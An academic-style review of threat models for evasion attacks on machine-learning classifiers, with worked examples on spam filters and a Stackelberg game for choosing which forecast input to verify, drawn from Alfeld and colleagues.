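# Threat models for decision-time attacks: what the attacker and the learner each know

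## What a threat model states, and the standard assumptions

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to past examples so that it gives useful outputs on new ones. For example, an email provider that wants to block spam collects messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It turns each message into a list of numbers (its features, such as how often each word occurs) and runs a training algorithm that gives every word a weight. After training, the weights stay fixed. When a new message arrives, the model adds up the weights of its words and blocks the message if the total is too high. The provider is the learner, the party that trains, deploys and defends the model.

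A spammer can try to get past a filter by changing her message, without altering the filter itself. She can misspell the words that count against her, or add words that mostly occur in ordinary mail. The message she would have sent if there were no filter is the clean instance, and the change she makes to it is a decision-time attack. Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use that name for attacks that change the inputs of an already trained model at prediction time. Other authors call these evasion, test-time, test-set or deployment-time attacks.

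Poisoning, or tampering with the training data, is a different attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with the same kind of filter. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" She first sends harmless messages made of the same words in another order, and waits for the provider to retrain the filter on them. A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two texts apart, so the new weights let the pitch through. Poisoning changes the model used on every later message, whereas a decision-time attack changes one input and leaves the model as it was. A filter that keeps retraining on its own incoming mail is vulnerable to both attacks.

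### Knowledge, capability and objective

Any defence stops some attackers and not others, so the claim that a defence works means little without a description of the attacker. That description is the core of a threat model. The usual scheme has three parts: what the attacker knows about the learner's system, what she can do to the input, and what she wants. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, set out their attacker this way, and Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, still do, writing the attacker as a triple (K, C, O) for knowledge, capability and objective. In their notation the attacker facing a clean instance x picks the change α that solves

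maximise g_O(f_K, x, α) over all α in A_C.

Here f_K is the model that the attacker believes the learner is using, A_C is the set of changes she can make, and g_O is her gain from the resulting output. A threat model needs to state these parts separately because a spammer with the right goal and plenty of freedom to rewrite her message can still fail if she chose her changes using a wrong guess at the filter's weights.

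**Knowledge.** Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2018), a history and survey of the field, lists what an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of this. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that an attack on it also works on the real one. A gray-box attacker knows some of this, typically the features and the type of model, but has to train a substitute on separately collected data. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. For example, someone attacking a network that classifies animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

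Papers do not all define these labels the same way. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a review of defences, takes white-box to include knowledge of any defence added to the classifier, such as a detector that flags odd inputs. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, defines a white-box attacker by access to the architecture, parameters, gradients and training data, with no mention of the defence. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "white-box" alone whether the attacker knows about the defence. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence in place is called an adaptive attack, and a threat model should specify whether it allows one.

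**Capability.** The perturbation set contains every change the attacker can make to a clean instance (or every altered input that can result). It is usually a norm ball. A norm measures the size of a change, and the norm ball of radius r around x contains every input x + δ where the size of δ is at most r, the attacker's budget.

Two features are enough to see how this works. Suppose a filter uses only the number of spam-like words in a message, x₁, and the number of ordinary words from some reference list, x₂, and blocks the message when x₁ − x₂ is above zero. Treat both as continuous for simplicity. The clean instance is (6, 3), with a score of 3, so the filter blocks it. Now give the attacker a budget of 2:

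- If the norm is the larger of the two changes (the ℓ∞ norm), the ball is a square. She can lower x₁ by 2 and raise x₂ by 2, which gives (4, 5) and a score of −1. The message gets through.
- If the norm is ordinary straight-line distance (ℓ2), the ball is a disc. Her best move lowers the score by 2√2, or about 2.83, and leaves it at 0.17. The filter still blocks the message.
- If the norm is the sum of the two changes (ℓ1), the ball is a diamond. She can lower the score by 2 at most, to 1, and the filter blocks the message comfortably.

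The same filter, message and budget give different results under different norms, so a radius doesn't describe the attacker unless its norm is stated.

**Objective.** A targeted attacker wants one particular output, while an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong output. The distinction disappears for a two-way spam filter, since the only wrong answer for a spam message is "legitimate". It matters when there are many classes or when the output is a number, such as a price. Older papers use "targeted" differently. Barreno et al. call an attack targeted when it is aimed at a particular input, such as one specific spam message, rather than at getting any spam through. Biggio and Roli avoid the ambiguity by using "error-specific" and "error-generic" for what most recent work calls targeted and untargeted.

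### Who knows what

Everything so far describes the attacker, but a defence depends just as much on what the learner knows about her. *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2017) is unusual in stating both. One of its examples is an insurer with a published pricing model and an applicant who may lie about her age or credit history. The paper's assumptions, which are close to the standard ones in work on defences, are as follows.

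| | Attacker | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Knows it in full, with the defence in place | Knows it |
| **Clean instance** | Knows it | Does not know it; receives only the altered input |
| **Perturbation set** | Knows it and picks a change from it | Knows the set, but not which change she picked |
| **Target** | Knows it | Does not know it |

It is deliberately pessimistic to assume that the attacker knows the model. Alfeld and colleagues rule out security through obscurity, so the insurer publishes both its model and its defence, and the applicant studies them before she fills in the form. This pessimism comes from computer security generally. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they would rather overestimate the attacker's capabilities than underestimate them.

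The learner doesn't know the clean instance, almost by definition. If the insurer knew the applicant's true age and credit history, it could restore them and undo the attack. The insurer also never learns how much money an attack lost it, because it can't compute the price it would have quoted on the true data. Assuming that the attacker knows the clean instance is natural when she lies about herself or writes her own spam, but less so when she intercepts other people's data on the way to the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that decision-time attacks in the literature all assume the attacker knows the input's true class, and they dispute that this holds for an interceptor.

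The target row is another worst-case assumption. The insurer does not know what price the applicant wants, how she values a near miss, or how much effort lying takes her, so it prepares for the worst combination.

The table's only assumption in the learner's favour is that the learner knows the perturbation set, which limits the attacker's changes. Alfeld and colleagues justify this by arguing that a learner who knows the attacker's constraints can work out the value of tightening them by legal or technical means. That is a good reason to analyse a known limit, but it is not evidence that learners in the field know the limit. The assumption matters because adversarial training fits a model to the worst inputs in the perturbation set around each training example, so someone must specify the set before training can begin.

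### How the assumptions formed

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could fool a linear filter (one that adds up weights) and leave the text readable. The attacker changed the words with the largest weights first, to keep the number of changes small. This work already made two of the later assumptions in rough form, that the spammer knows something about the weights and that she can change the message only within limits, since people must be able to read it for it to sell anything.

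Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew up the taxonomy that later work builds on, which classifies attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which reach the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not. Decision-time attacks are exploratory. Specificity runs from attacks on a single input to attacks on a broad class of them. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which get hostile inputs accepted, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. The paper also states at least part of the assumption about the model. It takes the learning algorithm to be common knowledge, as "a standard security practice", but Barreno and colleagues thought it unclear how much a learner gains by trying to keep the training data secret.

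The three axes do not include a bound on the attacker's changes. In the longer 2010 version, the same group assumed in general that the attacker could generate arbitrary inputs, noting only that many settings restrict her. Biggio and colleagues made the bound an explicit, adjustable part of the attacker model in 2013. Their attacker starts from a malicious sample x₀ and looks for the x that minimises the classifier's malice score, subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max. The distance d is supposed to reflect her effort or cost. For spam, it might be the number of words she can alter before the message loses its meaning. They raised d_max step by step to see how quickly each classifier failed, first against an attacker with perfect knowledge and then against one who had to train a substitute classifier on her own data.

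An episode from the same year shows why researchers settled on pessimistic assumptions about what the attacker knows. Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files they tried against a nonlinear classifier. They suspected that the nonlinearity was hard to invert. As Biggio and Roli tell it, the low rate reflected an attack that in effect suited linear classifiers, and an attacker who follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier's score (the direction in which the score changes fastest) can evade it without much trouble. Šrndić and Laskov co-authored the 2013 paper that demonstrated this, and they later used the method to show that PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust were also vulnerable.

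Szegedy and colleagues, whose work on image classifiers became widely known in 2014, were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. They expected to see changes to the background or the object, but the changes were almost imperceptible. This result made the subject famous. It also shifted the meaning of the bound, which had represented a limit on a spammer's effort and was now meant to keep changes to a picture too small for a human viewer to notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that many papers take for granted that the attacker must be stealthy, and treat a norm as a proxy for perception without further argument.

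In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow, who worked on some of the early image attacks, calls the norm ball "a toy game" and says that such games are not models of real-world security. He compares it to the fruit fly in biology, as a clear, hard problem that is useful for basic research. The researcher picks the radius so that the altered picture still shows the same thing, which gives every altered input a known correct label. This is a sound reason for choosing a radius in an experiment, but it is unrelated to what an attacker can do.

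### Why the learner's column is so often blank

The way threat models are defined partly explains why they can omit what the learner knows. Barreno and colleagues in 2010 defined a threat model as a profile of attackers, covering their motivation and capabilities but not the learner's knowledge. Most later schemes kept that structure. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, arranges its taxonomy by the type of learning method, the stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. An author can address every item on such a list without stating what the learner knows.

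A second reason, though this is more of a guess, may be that security practice supplies a default for the attacker's column, which is to assume she knows whatever is in doubt, and nobody has to defend that choice. The matching default for the learner would be to assume that he knows nothing, and very few defences could start from that assumption.

Earlier work had called for explicit assumptions about the attacker. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state the defender's goals and assumptions too, and to keep the roles of attacker and defender separate when they design a defence, choose the attack to test it with, and run the experiment. One person usually does all three, and what they know in one role influences what they do in the other. A researcher who knows which attack is coming can build a defence that relies on that knowledge without saying so. Their example is a detector trained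 on examples of particular attacks, which did well on those attacks and poorly when the attacker used a strategy it had not met. The unstated assumption was that the learner knows the attack method. They contrast this with what they call proactive defences, which the learner mounts without specific knowledge of the attacker's strategy, objective or knowledge.

Some attack papers also assume, without saying so, that the learner takes none of the usual precautions. Miller and colleagues object to papers that count an attack as successful even though a human monitor would find artefacts in the altered image suspicious, or when the classifier has no option to answer "don't know". They also mention attacks on data in transit that ordinary encryption would defeat.

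Some papers now describe the defender too. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) concerns attacks that use one fixed perturbation to make a classifier fail on a range of inputs, and its threat model lists the defender's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The defender has full access to the network and a small set of clean data, but cannot interfere with the network's original training. This is more than most papers specify, but the entries concern the model and the data. The most important thing the defender knows is that the attack will be a universal perturbation, and that appears in the title.

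Choi and colleagues take the strictest view of what the learner can be assumed to know. They write that, in practice, a defender almost never knows the attacker's beliefs, objective or capabilities, and reliably knows only the input that reached the model. On that view, anyone who assumes the learner knows the perturbation set should explain how the learner got that knowledge.

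## Writing the assumptions down as a game: a worked example

Alfeld and colleagues turn the assumptions in the table above into a game with two players. Bob, the learner, has a fixed prediction function f, which takes an instance x and returns f(x). Alice, the attacker, adds a change α to the instance before it reaches him. In the example that runs through their 2017 paper, Bob forecasts a stock price. He takes the prices for Wednesday and Thursday and computes

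Friday = 1.5 × Thursday − Wednesday

Saturday = 1.5 × Friday − Thursday

The second line uses Friday's forecast as if it were a real price. A false price for Thursday therefore affects Saturday's forecast both directly and through Friday's forecast, and the two effects can reinforce or cancel each other.

Bob's only defence is to check one of the two prices against an independent source, and Alice can't lie about the price he checks.

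### The order of moves

1. Bob picks a defence action β from a list B, and publishes it along with f.
2. Alice sees f, β and the clean instance x.
3. Alice picks a change α from A_β, the set of changes that β leaves open to her.
4. Bob receives x + α and predicts f(x + α). His loss is the distance between that prediction and f(x), the one he would have made on the clean instance.

Bob's loss compares two of his own forecasts and does not depend on the true price on Friday, so it does not penalize a model for forecasting badly on clean data.

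This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other then responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives two conditions for such a game: the leader cannot go back on the commitment, and the follower sees it before moving. An insurer with a published verification policy meets both fairly well. A forecaster has less reason to publish anything, but Alice may be able to work out his model anyway.

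Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, had already studied the game from Alice's side and shown how she might do this. Suppose Bob forecasts each day's value from the values of the two days before it. Alice knows that Tuesday's value was 2, and she sees Bob forecast 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. The Thursday and Friday forecasts give her two equations in the two unknown coefficients of Bob's model, and she solves them to get the exact values, 0.5 and −0.6.

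### Replacing an unknown attacker with the worst one

Alice wants to pull Bob's prediction towards a target t. She chooses the α in A_β that minimises

‖f(x + α) − t‖_A + g(α)

The first term is her own measure of how far the prediction misses her target, and g(α) is what the change costs her in effort. Bob assumes the worst about the four things he doesn't know (t, ‖·‖_A, g and x) and looks for the action that solves

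minimise over β in B: the maximum over x, t, ‖·‖_A and g of ‖f(x) − f(x + α)‖_B, where α is Alice's best choice given all of these.

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation (Alice's) sits inside another (Bob's). As it stands, Bob would have to search through every motive an attacker could have. Alfeld and colleagues prove that he can solve a much simpler problem and get the same answer:

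minimise over β in B: the maximum over x and over α in A_β of ‖f(x) − f(x + α)‖_B.

Alice's motives no longer appear. To see why, fix an action β and a clean instance x. Let e₁ be the largest loss that an attacker would cause, over all possible motives, and let e₂ be the largest loss that any change in A_β could cause.

- **e₁ is at most e₂.** Whatever an attacker wants, the change she settles on belongs to A_β, so it cannot hurt Bob more than the most harmful change in A_β does.
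- **e₁ is at least e₂.** Call the most harmful change α*. Now imagine an attacker whose target happens to be f(x + α*), who measures a miss the same way Bob does, and who finds all effort free. Choosing α* gives her exactly what she wants at no cost. She will pick it, or another change that leads to the same prediction, and Bob loses e₂ either way.

Bob cannot rule out this attacker, so e₁ = e₂ for every action and every instance, and his actions have the same ranking in both problems. Alfeld and colleagues call her a phantom adversary. Bob prepares for her even though he may never meet her.

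The last step also handles ties. In Bob's game, the phantom's tied replies all produce the same prediction, so it doesn't matter to Bob which she chooses. In other games, the follower can have several equally good replies that harm the leader by different amounts, so the leader has to make an assumption about which one she will pick. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) models a game of that kind and, as its title suggests, assumes she picks the one that harms the leader most.

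The game between Bob and a particular Alice is usually not zero-sum, because a real attacker's interests are rarely the exact opposite of his. For example, an insurance applicant who wants a low quote gains nothing by pushing it up, even though that would also be a loss for Bob. The phantom gains exactly what Bob loses, which makes their game zero-sum, so his best action is the minimax one, whose worst outcome is least bad.

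The first half of the proof holds for every attacker who stays within A_β, so the guarantee holds whatever Bob later learns about the attacker's motives. The second half requires the phantom to be a real possibility. Suppose Bob learned that faking Thursday's price would take more effort than it was worth to any attacker. He should then verify Wednesday, and nobody would attack him. But if he followed the minimax calculation, which ignores effort, he would still verify Thursday. A learner with beliefs about the attacker's goal needs a different calculation.

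Earlier game models of learning did give the learner this kind of knowledge. Brückner and Scheffer introduced the Stackelberg prediction game in 2011, and according to *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) they assumed that the learner knows the adversary's costs and possible actions perfectly. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study a version in which the learner knows the output z that the other side wants for each instance, and the weight γ that she puts on keeping her changes small. Against a linear model with weights w, her best reply turns the honest prediction w·x into

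(w·x + a z) / (1 + a), where a = ‖w‖² / γ.

The result is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one she wants, and larger model weights let her move it further toward the one she wants. The learner can anticipate this exact reply and choose w so that the manipulated predictions are close to the true labels. But the inner problem no longer disappears. Wei and colleagues describe the general problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. They can solve their version because both sides use squared loss, which reduces the game to a least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere. Bob knows less than their learner, but his problem is easier in one respect.

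The phantom also has to maximise the loss that Bob cares about. People who train classifiers usually care about the number of mistakes, but they train on a smoother substitute that is easier to optimise. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) show that using the usual substitute removes all guarantees about the trained classifier's robustness. They propose a bilevel form in which the two sides optimise different quantities.

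### Why the clean instance drops out of a linear model

Bob's simpler problem still has a maximum over x, the clean instance he never sees. For a linear predictor this goes away too. Write f(x) = Mx for a matrix M. Then

f(x + α) − f(x) = Mx + Mα − Mx = Mα.

The damage depends only on the change to the prices, so Bob can work out the worst attack before there are any prices, and he doesn't need to know x. For the same reason, hiding x from Alice does not reduce the worst case. She needs x only if she wants to move the forecast to a particular target, because then she has to know how far the honest forecast is from it.

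The cancellation fails for non-linear models, where the damage can depend on the clean instance, so it matters what Alice has seen. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTARG* that someone attacking a live forecast would see only a recent window of the data.

In the stock example, substituting the Friday formula into the Saturday one gives Saturday = 1.25 × Thursday − 1.5 × Wednesday. So M is

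| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| **Friday** | −1 | 1.5 |
| **Saturday** | −1.5 | 1.25 |

Suppose Alice has a budget of 1 in straight-line distance, so the squares of her two changes add up to at most 1. Bob's loss is the squared shift in Friday's forecast plus the squared shift in Saturday's.

If Bob verifies nothing, Alice can choose any point in a disc of radius 1. Multiplying by M stretches that disc into an ellipse, and the worst attack is a point that lands at an end of the ellipse's long axis. The distance from the ellipse's center to that end is the largest singular value of M, and the attack's direction in the original disc is the matching right-singular vector.

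Both come from the matrix MᵀM, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. Its diagonal entries are 3.25 and 3.8125, and its off-diagonal entries are both −3.375. The eigenvalues add up to 7.0625 and multiply to 1, so they solve

λ² − 7.0625λ + 1 = 0.

The larger root is about 6.92, which is Bob's worst loss with no inspection. This figure follows from Alfeld and colleagues' matrix, though they do not give it. Alice causes this loss by lowering Wednesday by 0.68 and raising Thursday by 0.74, or by doing the reverse.

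Verifying a day removes its column from M. Alice then has one price left to falsify and spends her whole budget on it.

| Bob verifies | Alice's worst change | Shift in Friday | Shift in Saturday | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wednesday −0.68, Thursday +0.74 | +1.78 | +1.94 | 6.92 |
| Wednesday | Thursday +1 | +1.50 | +1.25 | 3.81 |
| Thursday | Wednesday −1 | +1.00 | +1.50 | 3.25 |

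Bob should verify Thursday, which cuts his worst loss by 53%. Verifying Wednesday would cut it by 45%.

That answer depends on how he weighs the two forecasts. If he only cared about Saturday, verifying Thursday would leave a loss of 2.25 and verifying Wednesday would leave 1.56, so he should verify Wednesday. Wednesday becomes the better choice once he weights Saturday's squared error more than about 1.8 times as heavily as Friday's. A threat model that specifies Alice's budget but not the learner's loss is therefore not enough to determine which input to protect.

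The general result allows for such weights. Bob's loss becomes ‖VMα‖², where V holds the weights he puts on each output, and Alice's limit becomes ‖Gα‖ ≤ c, where G holds the weights on each input. Her perturbation set is then an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. Setting u = Gα/c turns the ellipsoid back into a unit ball, and the problem becomes

maximise ‖c V M G⁻¹ u‖² over ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

The answer is c² times the square of the largest singular value of VMG⁻¹, and standard software computes this quickly even for large matrices.

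To represent an inspection of input i, Alfeld and colleagues set row i and column i of G⁻¹ to zero. This is exact when each input has its own weight, as in all their experiments. If the constraint links inputs, so that lying about one day makes it easier to lie about another, zeroing G⁻¹ can give the wrong set of changes the attacker can still make. Deleting row i and column i from GᵀG and factoring the smaller matrix is safer.

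### Choosing which input to verify

Alfeld and colleagues tried the method on ten futures markets, including gold, natural gas and the Russian rouble. For each market they took about a month of daily settlement prices and fitted a linear model that uses five days of prices to forecast the next seven. Bob could verify one of the five days. Choosing the best day cut his worst-case loss by 78% (the rouble) to just over 97% (silver), compared with verifying nothing.

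Nobody carried out an attack in this experiment. The percentages come from ten sets of fitted coefficients and the assumption that Alice's perturbation set is a ball. The ball's shape affects them, but its size doesn't, because every loss in the comparison scales with c². The inputs were prices that anyone can download, so a real Bob could have checked all five. The 2016 paper has a more plausible scenario, in which Alice corrupts figures such as the amount of fuel in storage.

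The savings are probably so large because a model fitted to daily prices tends to put most of its weight on the last day, since tomorrow's price is usually close to today's. In the extreme case, a model that repeats the last price for all seven days has a worst loss of 7, and verifying that one price reduces the loss to zero. In all ten markets, the last day had the largest coefficient and was the best day to verify.

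That suggests two shortcuts, verifying the day with the largest coefficient or verifying the most recent day. To test them, Alfeld and colleagues drew 10,000 random five-day models, keeping only stationary ones (models whose forecasts don't grow without bound or drift over time).

| | Share of the 10,000 models |
|---|---|
| The day with the largest coefficient was optimal | about 55% |
| The last day was optimal | about 49% |
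| Both rules were optimal | about 29% |
| Neither rule was optimal | about 24% |

A day picked at random would be right about 20% of the time, so both rules do better than chance. They picked the same day in about 31% of models, and both were right in 29% of all models, so they were nearly always right when they agreed. The rules agreed in all the futures markets, which makes those markets a poor test of whether Bob needs the full calculation. The experiment counted how often each rule picked the best day but did not measure how much worse the wrong picks were.

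A model with two inputs and two forecasts shows why the rules fail. Let θ₁ be the coefficient on the most recent day and θ₂ the coefficient on the day before. Comparing the two columns of M, as in the stock example, gives an exact condition. Bob should verify the most recent day when

θ₁² + 2 > (θ₂ − 1)²

and the earlier day when the inequality runs the other way. The boundary is a hyperbola, which fits the "bat-wing" pattern that Alfeld and colleagues found when they computed the best action over a fine grid of such models. The stock example has θ₁ = 1.5 and θ₂ = −1, so the left side is 4.25 and the right side is 4, and Thursday wins narrowly.

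Now take θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −0.9. Thursday is the most recent day and has the larger coefficient, so both shortcuts say to verify it. But the forecasts are

Friday = Thursday − 0.9 × Wednesday

Saturday = Friday − 0.9 × Thursday = 0.1 × Thursday − 0.9 × Wednesday

Thursday affects Saturday's forecast by two routes that almost cancel, while Wednesday affects both forecasts nearly in full. Verifying Thursday leaves Bob with a worst loss of 1.62, compared with 1.01 if he verifies Wednesday. Following the shortcuts would make his worst loss about 60% higher than necessary.

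Forecasting more days adds more routes to the sum. Alfeld and colleagues repeated the two-input grid for forecasts of three, four and five days, and the boundary grew more complicated and changed shape between odd and even horizons. They concluded that no simple rule was likely to be optimal in general. Bob has little reason to use such a rule, since the exact calculation takes almost no time for a linear model.

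### Publishing the action or hiding the choice

Alfeld and colleagues consider only pure strategies, in which Bob picks one action and Alice sees it. Bob could instead choose his action at random, publishing the odds but keeping the result to himself, much as a tax office can announce how many returns it audits without saying which. This is still compatible with the rule against security through obscurity.

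The stock example gives an idea of how much this is worth. Suppose Bob verifies Wednesday with probability p and Thursday otherwise. Alice knows p but not how the draw came out, and an inspection restores the true price for the day he checks. A lie about Thursday then does damage only when he checks Wednesday, and the reverse. His expected loss is

p × 3.81 × α_T² + (1 − p) × 3.25 × α_W²

where α_T and α_W are Alice's changes to Thursday and Wednesday. She will put her whole budget on whichever day has the larger multiplier. Bob's best choice makes the two multipliers equal, which happens at p = 0.46, and his expected loss is then about 1.75. That is little more than half of the 3.25 he could guarantee with a published inspection.

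Randomising lowers Bob's loss only on average. In a week when he checks Wednesday and Alice has put everything on Thursday, he loses 3.81, which is more than he could lose with the published inspection. The benefit also depends entirely on Alice not seeing the outcome of the draw before she acts. As Conitzer points out for Stackelberg games in general, randomising cannot beat committing to the best single action if the follower sees which action was drawn. An insurer can keep its choice hidden if it asks an applicant for proof of age after she has submitted the form, but not if it prints the list of required documents on the form.

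Against the phantom, it makes no difference whether Alice knows the odds themselves. Conitzer notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. This may not hold against an attacker with her own goals. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies games where a defender spreads limited protection over several targets. It gives conditions under which the defender's best commitment is still a best response if the attacker can't observe it. The result fails in a relatively large number of games when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as Alice can when she falsifies two prices.

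### Where the method stops working

Bob solves his problem by computing the worst attack for each action and comparing the results, so he needs a finite list of actions. Alfeld and colleagues left continuous choices, such as how much effort to spend checking each input, to future work. Even a finite list can be too long to search. If Bob can verify any 10 of 50 inputs, he has about 10 billion actions to compare. His objective also ignores the resources each action takes, so the list should contain only actions he has the resources to carry out, or the solution will be to verify every input.

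Alfeld and colleagues suggest that an action could also be a choice between several models. The objective would then need an extra term, because Bob's loss measures how far an attack moves his forecast, not how accurate the forecast is. Without that term, Bob would choose a model that forecasts zero every day, since its worst-case loss is zero.

The singular-value calculation also requires Bob's loss and Alice's limit to be quadratic. An ellipsoid suits an attacker who can spread her changes across inputs, with each further change taking more effort than the last, but the attackers in the 2016 paper have other limits. One runs a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and inflates a website's traffic figures. She can add up to a fixed number of fake visits each day and cannot remove real ones, so her perturbation set is a box. Another holds a store of some commodity and can use it to inflate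 past values by a fixed total.

With a fixed total, Bob's worst loss is easy to find. His loss is a convex function of Alice's change, so it is largest at a corner of her perturbation set, and the corners that matter here are those where she puts the whole change on a single day. Bob therefore only has to check one case per day. In the stock example with a total of 1, his worst loss is 3.81 with no inspection. Verifying Wednesday doesn't lower it, because Alice would attack Thursday anyway.

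Bob's worst loss is also easy to compute for two other matching pairs. If Alice has the same cap on every input and Bob cares about his largest single error, his worst loss is the largest row sum of M, ignoring signs. If she has a cap on the total of her changes and he cares about the total of his errors, his worst loss is the largest column sum, again ignoring signs. (Alfeld and colleagues' text swaps these two rules.) With a cap of 1 and the largest-error loss, the two inspections in the stock example tie, each leaving a worst error of 1.5.

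Box constraints with squared loss are the hard case. The worst attack is again at a corner, but a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. With two prices and a cap of 1 on each, there are four corners, in two mirror-image pairs. If Alice raises both prices by 1, the effects mostly cancel and Bob loses 0.31. If she lowers Wednesday's price by 1 and raises Thursday's by 1, he loses 13.81. *Matrix p-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞* (2009) explains why no shortcut is likely in general. With a suitable choice of M, the search for the worst corner can encode a known NP-hard problem.

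For small models this hardly matters. The futures experiments used five inputs, which would give 32 corners, and a laptop can check them all immediately. Fifty inputs would give about 10¹⁵. Large cases are still easy when M has no negative entries, because nothing can cancel and the worst attack raises every input to its cap. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) covers a wider family of problems on such matrices.

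For other matrices, Bob can use an approximation. Lee, Tulsiani and colleagues (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms*, report that constant-factor approximation algorithms exist for a range of norms that includes a box limit with squared loss. These give Bob a rough estimate of his exposure, but they may not be accurate enough for choosing between actions, which he has to do in the game. The two inspections in the original stock example left losses only 17% apart, and an approximation with a larger error could rank two such actions in the wrong order.

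## Deciding what the attacker knows about the model

Bob's calculation assumes that Alice knows his forecasting model and his inspection policy before she moves. Anyone who writes a threat model for a working system has to decide whether a real attacker would know that much. Most papers on decision-time attacks make one of four assumptions about this.

| What the attacker has | How she attacks | What speaks for assuming it |
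|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the model and the defence | Searches for the best attack on her own computer | A defence that survives her best attack also survives attackers who know less |
| Query access | Sends inputs and watches the outputs | Anyone who can use the service has it |
| A substitute model | Builds the attack on her own model, then sends it | She needs nothing from the learner except that he accepts her input |
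| The model but not the defence | Attacks as if there were no defence | A defence that fails here needs no further testing |

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) see no justification for studying the last of these attackers, who doesn't know the defence exists. Stopping such an attacker is a bare minimum and doesn't indicate how well the defence will hold up later. Carlini and Wagner used this attacker in 2017 to show that some defences failed even under the easiest conditions. According to the guide, they now regret not making that purpose explicit, and discourage anyone from citing their paper to justify assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence. The assumption remains tempting for test-time defences, because an attacker who copied the model before the defence was added would not have the defence.

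### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. The only secret should be the key, a short piece of information that correspondents can change whenever they like. Armies lose equipment and people to the other side. They can replace a captured key quickly, but replacing a cipher means re-equipping everyone who uses it. Under this principle, designers don't have to publish a cipher, but they should plan as though the enemy already had it.

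Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. They think it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker can only send queries. The learner may hold back a small amount of information if he can efficiently generate a new secret when the old one leaks, and if an attacker who queries the system cannot learn anything about the secret.

A model's weights could serve as a key, since no user needs to see them, but they are hard to replace. Training a new model takes time and money, and it may not shut out someone who holds the old one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how well attacks carry over from one image classifier to another, using nine attacks and 181 models. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, undefended models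 misclassified 6% of clean test images. When the attacker altered the images using other undefended models, the average error was 77%. If attacks carry over this well between separate models, a learner who retrains on the same data after a leak probably gains little.

Queries are the other problem with treating weights as a key.

### How queries can stand in for knowledge

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows the filter perfectly, and asked how much she could learn about it by experiment. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. She can send any other message and see whether the filter blocks it. She also scores every message by how far it departs from her ideal sales pitch.

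Lowd and Meek call a class of filters ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some procedure always finds the lowest-cost message that gets through, using a limited number of queries. That number may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. The class is k-learnable if the procedure guarantees only a message whose cost is within k times the lowest. Neither definition requires the spammer to reconstruct the filter.

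To see how the search works, suppose a filter blocks a message when 2x₁ − x₂ is above 4, where x₁ is the number of spam-like words and x₂ the number of ordinary ones. The spammer doesn't know this rule. She has a pitch at (6, 2), which the filter blocks, and an ordinary message at (1, 6), which it lets through.

1. She turns the blocked message into the ordinary one a feature at a time. Changing x₁ gives (1, 2), which gets through. She now knows that x₁ matters and that raising it makes a block more likely.
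2. She tries values of x₁ between 1 and 6, halving the range each time, and finds that the verdict flips at 3.
3. She moves one unit into the blocked region, to (4, 2), and raises x₂ until the message gets through, which happens at x₂ = 4. Two extra ordinary words therefore make up for one spam-like word.
4. She returns to her pitch. She can get it through by cutting three spam-like words or by adding six ordinary ones, and she picks whichever costs her less.

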